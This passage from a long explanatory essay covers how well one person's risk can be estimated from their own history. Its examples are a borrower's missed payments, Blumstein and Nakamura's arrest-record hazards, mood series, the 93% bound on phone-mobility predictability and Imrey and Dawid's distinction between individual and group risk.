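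*n*(1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size, which the documentation of Stan, a program for statistical modelling, defines as the number of independent samples with the same estimation power. With a correlation of 0.5, a third of the months are left. Sixty months are worth about twenty.

The next table compares independent months with correlated ones for the same 5% borrower. It uses Crow and Miles's exact variance, which for short records is slightly smaller than the approximation.

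| Months | Standard error, independent | Standard error, *r* = 0.5 | Chance of a clean record, independent | Chance of a clean record, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.3 points | 10.3 points | 54% | 72% |
| 36 | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 16% | 39% |
| 60 | 2.8 points | 4.8 points | 5% | 21% |
| 600 | 0.9 points | 1.5 points | almost 0 | almost 0 |

When missed payments cluster, clean records are more common because the same number of missed payments falls into fewer bad spells. The rule of three then sets the upper limit on the monthly probability of a missed payment too low. After sixty clean months it gives 5%, but the correct limit is about 9.6% if the correlation between consecutive months is 0.5.

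The lender could correct for this if it knew *r*. But Crow and Miles's estimate of λ cannot be calculated from a record without errors, so the lender cannot use a clean history to judge how far to distrust it. In their simulations the estimate also tended to be too low. They had data on 20,000 telephone transmissions, far more than any lender has on one customer. Of these, 38 were wrong, and after an error the next transmission had about a 34% chance of being wrong too. By the formula, the 20,000 transmissions were equivalent to about 9,800 independent ones.

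The correlation between neighbouring months can also be a poor guide to how much information a record holds. For the borrower who switches between calm and strained periods, a long record is worth only about 24% as many independent months, because her correlations fade slowly as the months get further apart. The correlation between her neighbouring months is only 0.16, which on its own would suggest 72%.

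Seeing each month whether the borrower was under strain would not help the lender much. *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* (2015) gives the variance for the share of time that a two-state Markov chain spends in one state. This borrower's true share under strain is 20%, and after fifty years of monthly observation the standard error of the estimated share would still be about 7 percentage points.

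### A risk that drifts

So far, more history has always been better, but that changes if the risk itself moves. Suppose it moves by *d* each month in the same direction, and the lender estimates the current risk by averaging the latest *w* months. The average reflects the risk in the middle of this window, about *w*/2 months ago, so it is off by about *dw*/2. This error is called bias, and unlike random error, it grows with the length of the window. *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026) describes the same trade-off in another estimation problem, where shortening the window lowers the bias but raises the variance.

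For independent months, the expected squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*w* + (*dw*/2)²

Lengthening the window by one month lowers the variance by about *p*(1 − *p*)/*w*² and raises the squared bias by about *d*²*w*/2. The best window is the one at which these are equal, which gives

*w*³ = 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

If the borrower's risk changes by 0.1 percentage point a month, or 1.2 points a year, then *w*³ is 2 × 0.0475/0.001² = 95,000, and *w* is about 46 months. The variance contributes 0.00104 and the squared bias 0.00052, so the typical error is the square root of 0.00156, or about 4 percentage points. A lender that ignored her record and assumed her risk was zero would be off by 5 percentage points.

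The calculation treats the variance as if her risk had been 5% throughout, but her risk has drifted. If it rose to 5% over those 46 months, it began near zero, so fewer missed payments contributed random error, and the typical error is about 3.3 points. If it fell to 5%, the typical error is about 4.4 points. If instead her months have a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples, the best window lengthens to 66 months, and the typical error is about 5.7 points. This last case is possible only if her risk fell, because a rising risk would have started below zero. The lender would then do better to assume that she never misses a payment, which would be wrong by 5 points.

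With the best window, the formula gives a typical error of about 1.09 times the cube root of *p*(1 − *p*)*d*. Because of the cube root, the risk would have to drift eight times more slowly for the lender to halve its error.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, reach the same powers of the drift under the weaker assumption that the average can move in any direction by at most Δ per period. With one observation per period, the best window is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3), which they note is known to be the optimal order. Two papers from 2026 find the same powers in other problems. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* studies how to learn a classifier while the distribution changes, and finds that the part of the error due to drift grows with the cube root of the drift. *Online Bayesian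 Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* tracks the changing frequency of a rare class with a moving average that gradually discounts old cases, and finds that the best discount rate grows with the 2/3 power of the drift.

To choose the window this way, the lender has to know how fast the risk is drifting, which Han and colleagues say is generally unknown in practice. Their method picks a window from the data, and its error is of the same order as if the drift were known, but that order is still the cube root. The 4 points above apply when the lender already knows the right window.

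If the drift is steady, the lender could instead fit a straight line to the record and read off today's value. This removes the bias, but the estimate has about four times the variance of a plain average over the same months. To get the typical error down to 4 points, the lender would need about 122 months of data, during which her risk would have moved by 12 points. It cannot have risen by 12 points to reach 5%, because it would have started below zero. If it fell, it started at 17%, and the lender has to assume that it fell at the same rate for ten years.

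### How long it takes to notice a change

Perhaps the lender could use the whole record until something seems to change, then start again. But it would have to detect the change, and the numbers for detection are much worse.

Suppose that her risk doubles from 5% to 10% on a known date and is constant on either side of it. The lender compares the share of missed payments before and after, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two risks and *p̄* for their average, the usual approximation for the number of months needed on each side is

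*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The two terms in the square brackets come to 0.730 and 0.312. The square of their sum is 1.086, and dividing that by 0.05² gives 435. The lender needs that many months both before and after the change, a total of more than 72 years. A lender that cares only about increases can use a one-sided test, which reduces the total to 57 years. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring months would roughly triple either total.

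With records from the three years before a change and the three years after it, the lender could reliably detect only a rise in the borrower's risk from 5% to about 30%. If her risk drifted up by 0.1 percentage point a month, it would double from 5% to 10% in 50 months. It could double several times before her payments gave the lender good evidence of the first doubling.

Estimating one person's risk of a fairly rare event from that person's own record is difficult because a precise estimate requires decades of data and, as Hamaker warned, stationarity is less likely over long spans. The lender also cannot treat the lack of a visible change as evidence that the risk has been stable, because a record short enough to be relevant would usually look much the same whether or not the risk had changed. The drift of 0.1 point is only an illustration. How fast real risks change is an empirical question,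 but one person's record of missed payments is poor evidence for answering it.

### Events that happen once

For some outcomes there is no personal frequency. Nobody has a record of their own deaths, and someone who has never had a heart attack has a record of only zeros. The rule of three would put a 40-year-old's yearly risk of a first heart attack below 3/40, or 7.5%, which is too high a limit to be much use. Counting 480 months instead of 40 years gives the same limit, since 3/480 a month is 7.5% a year.

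The rule gives absurd results for death. Its upper limit on yearly risk is 7.5% for a 40-year-old but only 3.3% for a 90-year-old, because the older person has survived longer. The actual risk rises with age, and anyone the rule could be applied to is alive, so their record never includes a death.

Imrey and Dawid discuss an attempt to put a margin of error on this sort of individual risk. Critics of a violence risk tool took a category of 116 offenders, of whom 35% had reoffended. Wilson's formula gave an interval of 27% to 44% for the group. The critics then set the number of people, *n*, to 1, got 3% to 91%, and presented this as the interval for an individual. Imrey and Dawid reply that no single person can be 35% of a reoffender, and that changing *n* does not turn a formula about a group into one about a person. Without repeated outcomes from that person or further assumptions, there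 is no interval for a truly individual risk, not even a very wide one.

They illustrate this with two populations. In one, everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending, while in the other, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. If each person is observed only once, a random sample of two people from either population has a 36% chance of containing two reoffenders, a 48% chance of containing one and a 16% chance of containing none. Larger samples don't distinguish the populations either. Observing each of ten people five times would, because everyone in the second population would do the same thing every time.

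### When a personal record is enough

The argument depends on the event being rare. Imrey and Dawid list migraines, epileptic seizures and new tooth decay among the conditions whose risk can be estimated from a person's own past, as long as the condition is stable. Suppose someone has a migraine on 20% of days, and their risk drifts by 0.1 point a month, like the borrower's. If the days are independent, the best window is 660 days, and the typical error is 1.9 points. Detecting a doubling to 40% takes 82 days of data on each side of the change, less than six months in all. Migraines on neighbouring days are surely correlated, but even a correlation of 0.5 would only lengthen that to about sixteen months.

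Epilepsy specialists already use a personal record in this way. According to *Prognosis of people with focal epilepsy treated with anti-seizure medications (ASMs)*, a 2025 review, the International League Against Epilepsy counts patients as seizure-free after 12 months without a seizure or three times their longest gap between seizures before treatment. The "three" comes from the rule of three. *International veterinary epilepsy task force consensus proposal*, which considers the same standard for dogs and cats, specifies that the longer period applies and adds that only patients with frequent seizures reach the intended 95% certainty that the treatment has helped. A patient whose longest gap was two weeks reaches three times that gap in six weeks, but the outcome counts as "undetermined" until a year has passed. A patient whose longest gap was ten months has to wait two and a half years.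 The 5% borrower goes 20 months between missed payments on average, so a similar standard would require at least five years without a missed payment before concluding that she had improved.

Designers of drug trials deal with the problem by choosing their patients. Kerr, Kok and colleagues (2025) explain in *L-Relationship between uncertainty and average seizure frequency in clinical trials* that trials of seizure drugs need inclusion criteria under which seizure frequency can be measured reliably. A lender cannot select customers in this way, because it would have to lend only to people who default often.

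Slow drift also helps, but only for someone with a long record. If the borrower's risk moves by 0.01 point a month, the best window is 212 months, nearly 18 years, and the typical error is 1.8 points. To get the error down to 1 point, the lender would need 59 years of records and a risk that moved by no more than about 0.02 point a year. Rare, sudden changes do less harm to the estimate than constant drift, because all the data since the last change is usable. Han and colleagues show that their method then does about as well as it would if the date of the change were known. Even so, a borrower whose life changed three years ago has only three years of usable data.

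The most promising way to reduce the history needed is to measure something besides the event. Suppose the borrower misses a payment whenever her balance on the due date is below the amount owed, and these balances follow a normal distribution. The lender can then estimate her risk from the average and spread of the balances, so a month in which she only just managed to pay also counts as evidence. For a risk of 5%, this roughly halves the number of months needed for a given precision. For a risk of 0.1%, it divides the number by about fifteen, but the estimate then depends heavily on the normal distribution being right for extreme months, which the lender has hardly ever seen.

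Frequent measurements can also reveal a change directly. Imrey and Dawid cite studies in which researchers held weekly interviews with 132 mentally ill people at high risk of violence, and with people who knew them, about violence, treatment, trouble with the law and other parts of their lives. A lender that sees wages stop arriving in an account can suspect that something has happened without waiting 435 months. But if this is the borrower's first lost job, her own record cannot show how much it raises her risk.

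## How far people's behaviour stays the same over time

Criminal records can show how one personal risk changes over decades, because states keep them that long and for many people. In *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, Blumstein and Nakamura (2009) examined 27 years of records for more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest in New York State was in 1980. They wanted to know how long someone has to go without another arrest before an employer can disregard the first.

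For each year *t* after that arrest they calculated a hazard, which is the probability of a new arrest for somebody who has had none so far:

*h*(*t*) = (people whose next arrest comes in year *t*) / (people with no new arrest before year *t*)

After an initial period, the hazard fell steadily with each clean year. Blumstein and Nakamura cite similar results from elsewhere, including a study of 962 felons in Essex County, New Jersey. Half of those who were arrested again were arrested within 2.2 years, and 30% of the whole group had no later arrest in more than twenty years. The decline is also steep for sexual offences. In 21 pooled samples with a total of 7,740 sexual offenders, the high-risk group had a 22% chance of a recorded new sexual offence within five years of release. For members of this group who had gone ten years without reoffending, the chance over the next five years was 4.2%.

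An employer needs something to compare the hazard with. Blumstein and Nakamura first used the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age. The table shows how many years without a new arrest it took for the hazard to fall to that rate.

| First arrest for | At age 16 | At age 18 | At age 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
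| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

These times are probably too short. The population's rate is the number of arrests divided by the number of people, so someone arrested three times in a year counts three times in that rate but only once in the hazard. The New York records also leave out arrests in other states, as Blumstein and Nakamura acknowledge.

People with no arrests are a stricter comparison. Their yearly risk of a first arrest peaked at 16, when it was below 3%. For people first arrested at 18, the yearly risk of another arrest moved towards the never-arrested group's risk but was still higher after twenty years. An employer willing to accept 5 percentage points of extra risk could disregard a property offence after 4.8 years and a violent one after 8.

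### A falling rate among people who never change

The falling hazard does not prove that anybody's risk fell. Suppose that half of a group of offenders have a 30% risk of arrest every year for life, and the other half have a 5% risk. In the first year the hazard is the average, 17.5%. But the high-risk people tend to be arrested sooner, so after five years they make up only 18% of those who have not been arrested again, and the hazard is 9.5%. After ten years it is 6.1%.

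This population has the same structure as the one with two fixed kinds of borrower, so the arrests form a stationary process even though the hazard has dropped by almost two-thirds. The employer is still right to treat ten clean years as good news, because they are evidence about which kind of person the applicant has been all along.

Researchers could use records that continue past the next arrest to tell this sorting apart from real change. If each person's risk is fixed, the order of the years makes no difference, so two years with arrests followed by eight without should be as common as eight years without arrests followed by two with them. If people settle down as they get older, the first pattern should be more common. Blumstein and Nakamura's hazards cover only the time up to the next arrest, so they can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

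The arrest rate of the whole population is better evidence of change in people's behaviour, because people stay in the population after an arrest and arrests therefore don't change its makeup.

### Ageing and a crime wave

Blumstein and Nakamura report the level at which each hazard met the population's rate. These levels also show how the population's rate varied with age and date. Around 1984 it was 10.5% for New Yorkers aged about 21, 9.8% for those aged 22 and 8.6% for those aged 24, or about 6% lower in relative terms with each additional year of age. This fits the usual finding in criminology that offending peaks in the late teens or early adulthood and then declines steadily, although the three groups were born in different years and their rates may have differed for other reasons too.

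The group who were 21 in 1984 had an arrest rate of 10.3% in 1988, almost the same as four years earlier. If ageing were the only influence, their rate would have fallen to about 8.6% by the time they were 24. Violent crime rose sharply in the late 1980s, and the National Institute of Justice's *'Redemption' in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (2009) connects the rise with the recruitment of young people to sell crack. For this group, the effects of ageing and the crime wave roughly cancelled out, so someone who looked only at their arrest rate would have concluded that nothing was changing.

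Blumstein and Nakamura allowed for the crime wave by comparing former offenders with people of the same age who lived through the same years. But they had to assume stationarity to estimate the risk of people who had never been arrested, since no register lists them. They took the number of New Yorkers of a given age in 1980 and subtracted all the first arrests that year at younger ages. For 30-year-olds, this meant assuming that first arrests at age 18 were as common in 1968, when they were 18, as in 1980.

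That is doubtful, because 1980 was a peak year for crime. If first arrests were rarer in earlier years, the subtraction removes too many people. The remaining group is then too small, its estimated risk of a first arrest is too high, and former offenders' risk appears to fall to that level too soon.

### Turning points

A marriage, a new job or an illness can change someone's risk much faster than ageing does. Blumstein and Nakamura consider it well established that a stable marriage and employment strongly predict that someone will stop offending. This may be partly because people who are already settling down find it easier to marry and to keep a job, so their risk may start to fall before the marriage or job that seems to lower it.

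*Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time* distinguishes "static" risk factors, such as demographics and criminal history, from "dynamic" ones, which can change or respond to treatment. Tools that use only static factors are poorly suited to assessing whether a person's risk has risen or fallen. Dynamic factors can reflect such a change, but they may take more time and expertise to score, and someone has to score them again after the person's life has changed.

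Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, describe a study that tracked negative mood in a single patient who later relapsed into depression. Before the relapse, the autocorrelation of the patient's moods increased, meaning that each report resembled the previous one more closely than before. The series had therefore stopped being stationary before the relapse. Such a warning is hard to act on in time, because higher autocorrelation also makes the record equivalent to fewer independent observations.

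### After-effects and lasting differences

One event can also change the risk of the next. A first arrest might raise the risk of another, since many employers are reluctant to hire people with a criminal record, and people without work may be more likely to offend again. People whose first arrest was for burglary at 16 still had a yearly arrest risk of 10.5% at about 21, after almost five years without another arrest, compared with less than 3% for people of that age who had never been arrested.

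An arrest at 16 may itself raise a person's risk of later arrests, which economists call state dependence. But people arrested at 16 probably differed from their classmates before the arrest, which economists call heterogeneity. Both explanations predict that people with past arrests will have more future arrests than people without them.

To separate the two, a researcher needs a sequence of several outcomes for each of many people. For example, over four months, some borrowers have the record miss, miss, pay, pay, and others have miss, pay, miss, pay. Both records start with a missed payment, end with a payment and contain two of each. If borrowers differ in risk but each one's risk is fixed, the two records are equally common.

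Now suppose that a borrower's risk is *p*₁ after a missed payment and *p*₀ after a payment made. Given that she missed the first payment, the probabilities of the two records are

miss, miss, pay, pay: *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₀)

miss, pay, miss, pay: (1 − *p*₁)*p*₀(1 − *p*₁)

Dividing the first by the second gives

*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / [*p*₀(1 − *p*₁)]

which is the odds of missing a payment after a missed one, divided by the odds after a payment made. If a missed payment doubles everyone's odds of missing the next, the first record is twice as common as the second. This holds for a careful borrower whose risk goes from 5% to 9.5% and for a careless one whose risk goes from 40% to 57%. A lender can therefore pool all its customers and measure the after-effect without knowing how much they differ.

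The comparison can still mislead if risks change for other reasons. When everyone's risk is falling, missed payments come early, which also makes "miss, miss, pay, pay" more common. The lender can check for this with the mirror-image records, because an after-effect makes "pay, pay, miss, miss" more common than "pay, miss, pay, miss", while a falling risk makes it rarer.

Temporary bad spells are hard to rule out as an explanation for repeated missed payments. A borrower who is short of money for two months may miss two payments in a row even if the first does nothing to cause the second, and her record will look the same as if the first had caused the second.

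As with Pólya's urn, it takes an experiment to be sure whether one event raises the risk of the next. If a court sealed a random half of all first arrests so that employers could not see them, a lower rearrest rate in that half than in the other would show how much of the later risk comes from having a visible record. The comparison would not measure other effects of an arrest, such as new acquaintances made in custody.

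### Moods over weeks and months

Psychologists study shorter periods by asking people several times a day about their mood, their sleep or who they are with. How often such series are stationary depends on what one tests for. Hamaker points out that trends, daily cycles, unit roots and changes in variance are different kinds of non-stationarity and have different tests. If a person's average mood stays level but the ups and downs get larger, the series could pass a test for a trend but fail one for constant variance.

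A series can also pass a test of stationarity because the study has too little data to detect a change. Suppose a study asks someone about their mood five times a day for two weeks, and neighbouring answers have a correlation of 0.5 that fades in the same way as the borrower's. Each week's 35 answers are then worth about 12 independent ones. The person's average would have to change by about 1.2 standard deviations between the two weeks for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A standard deviation is the typical distance of an answer from the person's own average, so this is a large change in mood. The study would miss many smaller changes, and the researcher would report that the series was stationary.

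Zuidersma and colleagues plotted the weekly depression symptoms of 267 people over three years. All were depressed at the start. Most had substantial fluctuations afterwards, and very few followed the group's average course even roughly. As with the borrower's calm and strained periods, these fluctuations do not prove that anyone's process was non-stationary. An improvement after the start would not prove it either, because the researchers had chosen people who were unwell at the time, and some of them would drift back to their usual state anyway.

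The relation between two measurements can also differ from person to person. Patients with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average, but a study that followed 30 individuals found that the way each person's mood and cortisol changed together varied greatly. A model that forecasts mood from cortisol may therefore need to be fitted to each person separately, and it then depends on that person's relation between the two staying the same.

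Medical researchers can reduce this dependence with an "n-of-1" trial, in which a single patient alternates between a treatment and a placebo in random order. Zuidersma and colleagues argue that it is safer to assume that a patient is similar to how they were a little while ago than that two groups of patients are similar to each other. This seems to understate the strength of ordinary trials, where random assignment makes the groups alike on average. But switching several times does protect the comparison from slow drift, because a patient who is gradually recovering will recover during the placebo weeks too.

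### The phone-location study and its 93% bound

The strongest evidence that behaviour is regular comes from a 2010 study of three months of mobile-phone records from 45,000 people, after exclusions. The records showed the nearest tower each time someone used their phone, and each tower served about 3 square kilometres on average. The study concluded that an ideal method could predict a typical user's tower in the next hour at most about 93% of the time. This limit was at least 80% for every user, and people who regularly covered hundreds of kilometres were as predictable as those who stayed within about ten.

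The study derived this number from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, without making any forecasts. A random choice among 64 equally likely places has an entropy of 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64, and a perfectly predictable sequence has an entropy of 0. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the derivation, which goes roughly as follows.

1. Write down the person's tower for each of *n* consecutive hours.
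2. At each hour *i*, find the shortest stretch starting there that has not occurred earlier in the record, and call its length Λᵢ. In a repetitive life one has to read a long way before coming to anything new, so these lengths are large.
3. Estimate the entropy as *S* = *n* log₂ *n* / ΣΛᵢ. The method comes from data compression, where repetitive files also shrink the most.
4. Let Π be the probability that the best possible guess is right, and *N* the number of places the person visits. For a given Π, uncertainty is greatest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other *N* − 1 places. The entropy therefore cannot exceed −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(*N* − 1).
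5. Find the Π at which this expression equals *S*. A higher Π would make the expression smaller than *S*, which is impossible, so this Π is the upper bound.

The inequality in step 4 is Fano's inequality. It holds for each possible history separately, and Xu and colleagues show that it also holds for the average over all histories. A typical user in the 2010 study had an entropy of about 0.8 bits. With 64 places, step 5 then gives 93%.

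*On Predictability of Time Series (2018)* examines several ways of misreading the original description of the calculation and finds that all of them make people look too predictable. One is to use different logarithms in steps 3 and 5. Xu and colleagues' own review gives a natural logarithm in one formula and base 2 in the other. Using both formulas as printed would turn a true 0.8 bits into 0.55 and raise the bound on predictability from 93% to about 95%.

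Missing data are a bigger problem. For a typical user, about 70% of the hours had no call and therefore no location, so the researchers had to extrapolate the entropy of a complete record. Smolak, Siła-Nowicka and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability*, tested this step on 100 nearly complete records from London by deleting up to 60% of the entries. With hourly data, the original method's entropy estimates were off by 25% on average, and a later method's by about 6%.

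The calculation also assumes stationarity. Step 3 measures how often past patterns recurred, and the result applies to the future only if those patterns keep recurring at the same rate. *Collective Prediction of Individual Mobility Traces with Exponential Weights (2015)* describes this as plausible for a few weeks or months, but over many years most people travel, move house or change their routines considerably. The paper proposes checking whether the estimated entropy keeps fluctuating as the record grows. If it does, the record is not close to stationary, although the paper notes that a record might also be too short for its regularities to show.

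The daily cycle in people's behaviour need not violate the stationarity assumption, because the method ignores the time of day. A forecaster who knows that it is three in the morning therefore has information that the bound does not account for.

### How much of the 93% is people staying put

A guess that a person will still be where they were an hour ago is usually right. Researchers often call this tendency "stationarity", which is different from the statistical property of the same name. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, measured it with satellite positioning data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, most of them students. Using hourly steps and areas about as large as those in the 2010 study, they found an upper bound of 95.5% on how accurately a person's next location could be predicted. Guessing that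 each person would stay put was right 88.3% of the time.

They then ignored how long each person stayed in a place and recorded only the order of the person's stops, so a night at home counted once and the task was to predict where the person would go next. The upper bound fell to 71%. A simple model fitted to each person, which predicts the place that has most often followed the current one, was right 40% of the time.

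The bound depends on the length of the time step and the size of the areas because these determine how often a person counts as having moved. Ikanovic and Mollgaard conjecture that it approaches 100% as the time step shrinks to zero or the areas grow without limit, since in either case the person will almost certainly be in the same area at the next step. Smolak and colleagues tested a much wider range of scales on 500 Londoners, with about a month of data for each. For predicting a person's area in the next time step, the bound rose from 88% with the smallest grid squares to almost 100% with the largest. For predicting the next place visited, it rose from 36% to 80%.

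Lengthening the time step at first lowered the upper bound on how accurately people's locations could be predicted, because more could happen between observations. With steps of several days, the bound rose again towards 100%, because each person's record shrank to one repeated place. Smolak and colleagues note that published bounds range from 43% to 95%. A figure such as 93% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the time step and spatial resolution behind it.

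*Multiscale entropy rate analysis of complex mobile agents* adds that the 2010 study established its result only for people who used their phones regularly, most of them in cities. The study included only people who averaged at least one call every two hours, which could favour those with particular routines.

### Forecasts that beat the bound

Some forecasts of people's locations have been more accurate than the estimated upper bound on accuracy. One study of 500,000 phone users in Côte d'Ivoire estimated a bound of 88% for predicting a person's location from day to day, but a simple model that used only the person's previous location achieved 91%. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019), in *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, compared seven methods on three datasets and found that neural networks designed to remember long sequences also exceeded the estimated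 bound.

Fano's inequality is sound, so the error probably comes from the entropy estimate. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute it to dependence between distant parts of a person's record, which the compression method misses. Someone who visits their parents on the first weekend of each month is quite predictable, but short repeated stretches of the record hardly show this regularity. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility (2018)* also finds that the estimate approaches the true entropy very slowly and is usually too high, which makes the bound too low, especially when the record is short or the person visits many places.

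The researchers in the Côte d'Ivoire study offered another explanation, that the people who were predicted more accurately than the bound allows had non-stationary records. Kulkarni and colleagues take "non-stationary" to mean that these people moved around more, and reply that this should make them harder to predict. The explanation is more reasonable if the word has its statistical meaning, because the entropy estimate comes with no guarantee for a process whose statistical properties change over time.

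Other errors push the bound up. The original formula treats every place in a person's record as a possible next stop, even one on the other side of the country. Xu and colleagues describe a correction that counts only the places that have directly followed the person's current place in the record. It lowered the bound by more than 30% at some resolutions. Because there are errors in both directions, the 93% is better read as a sign that people's movements are very repetitive than as a limit on how well anyone could predict them.

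The Côte d'Ivoire study is more useful as direct evidence that a person's own history can support forecasts. Always guessing the person's most frequent place was right about 80% of the time, and taking the previous location into account raised this to over 90%. Accuracy improved with the length of the history and then levelled off. Predicting one location a day is not very hard, though, since people spent over 80% of their time in their five most visited places. Kulkarni and colleagues remark that some early phone studies in effect predicted only where a person's home was.

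We can also learn little about risk from high accuracy of this sort. The borrower with a constant 5% risk of missing each payment has an entropy of 0.29 bits a month. There are only two possible outcomes, so the last term in the formula disappears and the bound is 95%. The lender can reach it by predicting every month that she will pay. Those predictions would look as impressive as the ones from the phone records but would never identify a missed payment in advance.

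### How long different behaviours stay stable enough

A person's record is most useful for predicting things they do every day. Three months contain about 2,200 hours, so a phone company can learn a customer's routine long before most customers move house or change jobs. Over a few weeks or months, a person's past locations are a good guide to whether they will be at home or at work tomorrow. They are much less reliable for predicting where the person will go after leaving either place, and they are a poor guide to next year's routine.

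Mood is less stable. Two weeks of answers about mood can describe a person's usual range and daily rhythm during those weeks, but the three-year records of depression give little reason to expect the same pattern to last much longer.

Arrest rates change more slowly, but arrests are also far rarer. Going by the 1984 figures, the arrest rate for people in their early twenties would overestimate the same people's rate three years later by nearly a fifth. An insurer or employer could accept that error for a group. But a person with a yearly risk of 10% would wait ten years between arrests on average. In that time a 16-year-old becomes 26, and the risk that the first arrest reflected has probably gone.

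Low risk seems to last longer. Among the Essex County felons who stayed free of crime for ten years after their conviction, only 3.3% were convicted again in the next ten. This is a group rate, and some members may have been more likely to reoffend than others. But an employer who treated all of them as safe after the first ten years would have been wrong about one in thirty over the next decade.

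## Estimating one person's risk from other people's records

To estimate a borrower's 5% monthly risk to within 1 percentage point, a lender needs 152 years of her payments, or about 1,825 monthly outcomes. One month of payments from about 1,825 borrowers who all share that risk gives the same precision, because the formula uses the number of outcomes regardless of whose they are. No borrower's risk then has to stay the same for decades. The lender can also estimate the risk of events that happen to a person only once, such as death.

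But all 1,825 payments now fall in the same month, so anything that hits many borrowers at once, such as a jump in energy prices, distorts the estimate. If any two borrowers' outcomes in the same month have a correlation of ρ, the share of *n* borrowers who miss a payment has variance

(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, this variance approaches *p*(1 − *p*)ρ instead of zero. With a correlation of only 0.01, the typical error for a 5% risk never falls below about 2.2 percentage points, however many borrowers the lender adds. To reduce the error further, the lender has to add more months of data, which again requires assuming that the process behind the payments is stationary.

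The lender also loses sight of the borrower herself. It has estimated an average over 1,825 people, and she may not be average.

### One outcome per person

Two populations of offenders described by Imrey and Dawid show that a group's average risk is not enough to determine each member's risk. Everyone in the first population has a 60% risk of reoffending, while in the second, 60% are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to.

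One outcome per person cannot distinguish the two populations, because a person picked at random reoffends with probability 0.6 in both. In the divided population, chance affects only who is sampled, but the probabilities for two people are the same as in the other population: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 that both reoffend, 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 that one does and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 that neither does.

Whatever the mixture of risks, if researchers observe each person only once, only the average risk affects the data. A study of a million offenders would estimate the 60% average very precisely, but it would not show whether any individual's risk was 60%.

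A second outcome from each person changes this. The probability that someone reoffends both times is the average of the squared risks, which equals the squared average plus the variance of the risks. It is 0.36 in the uniform population and 0.60 in the divided one, and the difference of 0.24 is the variance of the individual risks. With five outcomes from each of ten people, the populations are almost impossible to confuse. A person in the uniform population does the same thing all five times with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or about 9%, and the chance that all ten do, as they would in the divided population, is about 3 in 100 billion. (Imrey and Dawid's text swaps the two populations at this point, which is evidently a slip.)

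The comparison depends on each person's risk staying the same from one observation to the next. Suppose that each January a random 60% of people become certain to reoffend that year, and the rest become certain not to. Each person's record would then look like a series of tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and a researcher would conclude that everyone had a steady risk of 60%. So the lender doesn't need long histories to estimate the group's average, but it does need repeated outcomes and some stability in each person's risk to learn how much people differ.

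Surveys have the same limitation. Matilda's *Ecological fallacy*, an article on a research-methods website at Utrecht University, gives the example of a survey in which 1% of teenagers report a panic attack in the past two weeks. If every teenager had a 1% risk each fortnight, regardless of whether they had an attack before, about 23% would have at least one in a year. If 1% had attacks every fortnight and the others never did, the yearly figure would be 1%. Surveying the same teenagers again, rather than a new sample, would help to tell these cases apart.

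### Individual and individualised risk

A group's risk is the average of its members' individual risks. Imrey and Dawid use the term "individualised risk" for the group risk of people who resemble a given person, such as everyone with the same test score. Narrowing the group probably makes its members more alike, but the group's risk is still an average over other people.

They blame much of the confusion on phrases like "her risk", which make the number sound like a property of the person. Dawid quotes the actress Angelina Jolie, who wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because she carried a faulty gene, "although the risk is different in the case of each woman." The 87% presumably came from the records of other women with the gene. Many of those women might have had a risk close to 87%, or the group might have included a mixture of much higher and much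 lower risks.

Hart, Cooke and Michie tried to calculate a margin of error for a single offender and concluded that scores of this kind were too imprecise for courts to use. Imrey and Dawid reply that no method can provide tight bounds for a truly individual risk, so courts that insisted on them would have to give up every form of risk assessment, including a psychiatrist's opinion.

They also argue that a court can benefit from the scores without knowing individual risks. The next table gives the results for this tool, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts violent offenders into nine categories.

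| Category | People | Violent again | Share | 95% interval from this category alone | 95% interval from a curve fitted to all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% | 0–26% | 2–6% |
| 2 | 71 | 6 | 8% | 4–17% | 5–10% |
| 3 | 101 | 12 | 12% | 7–20% | 9–16% |
| 4 | 111 | 19 | 17% | 11–25% | 16–24% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% | 27–44% | 27–35% |
| 6 | 96 | 42 | 44% | 34–54% | 40–51% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% | 44–66% | 53–67% |
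| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% | 58–88% | 66–80% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 70–100% | 76–89% |

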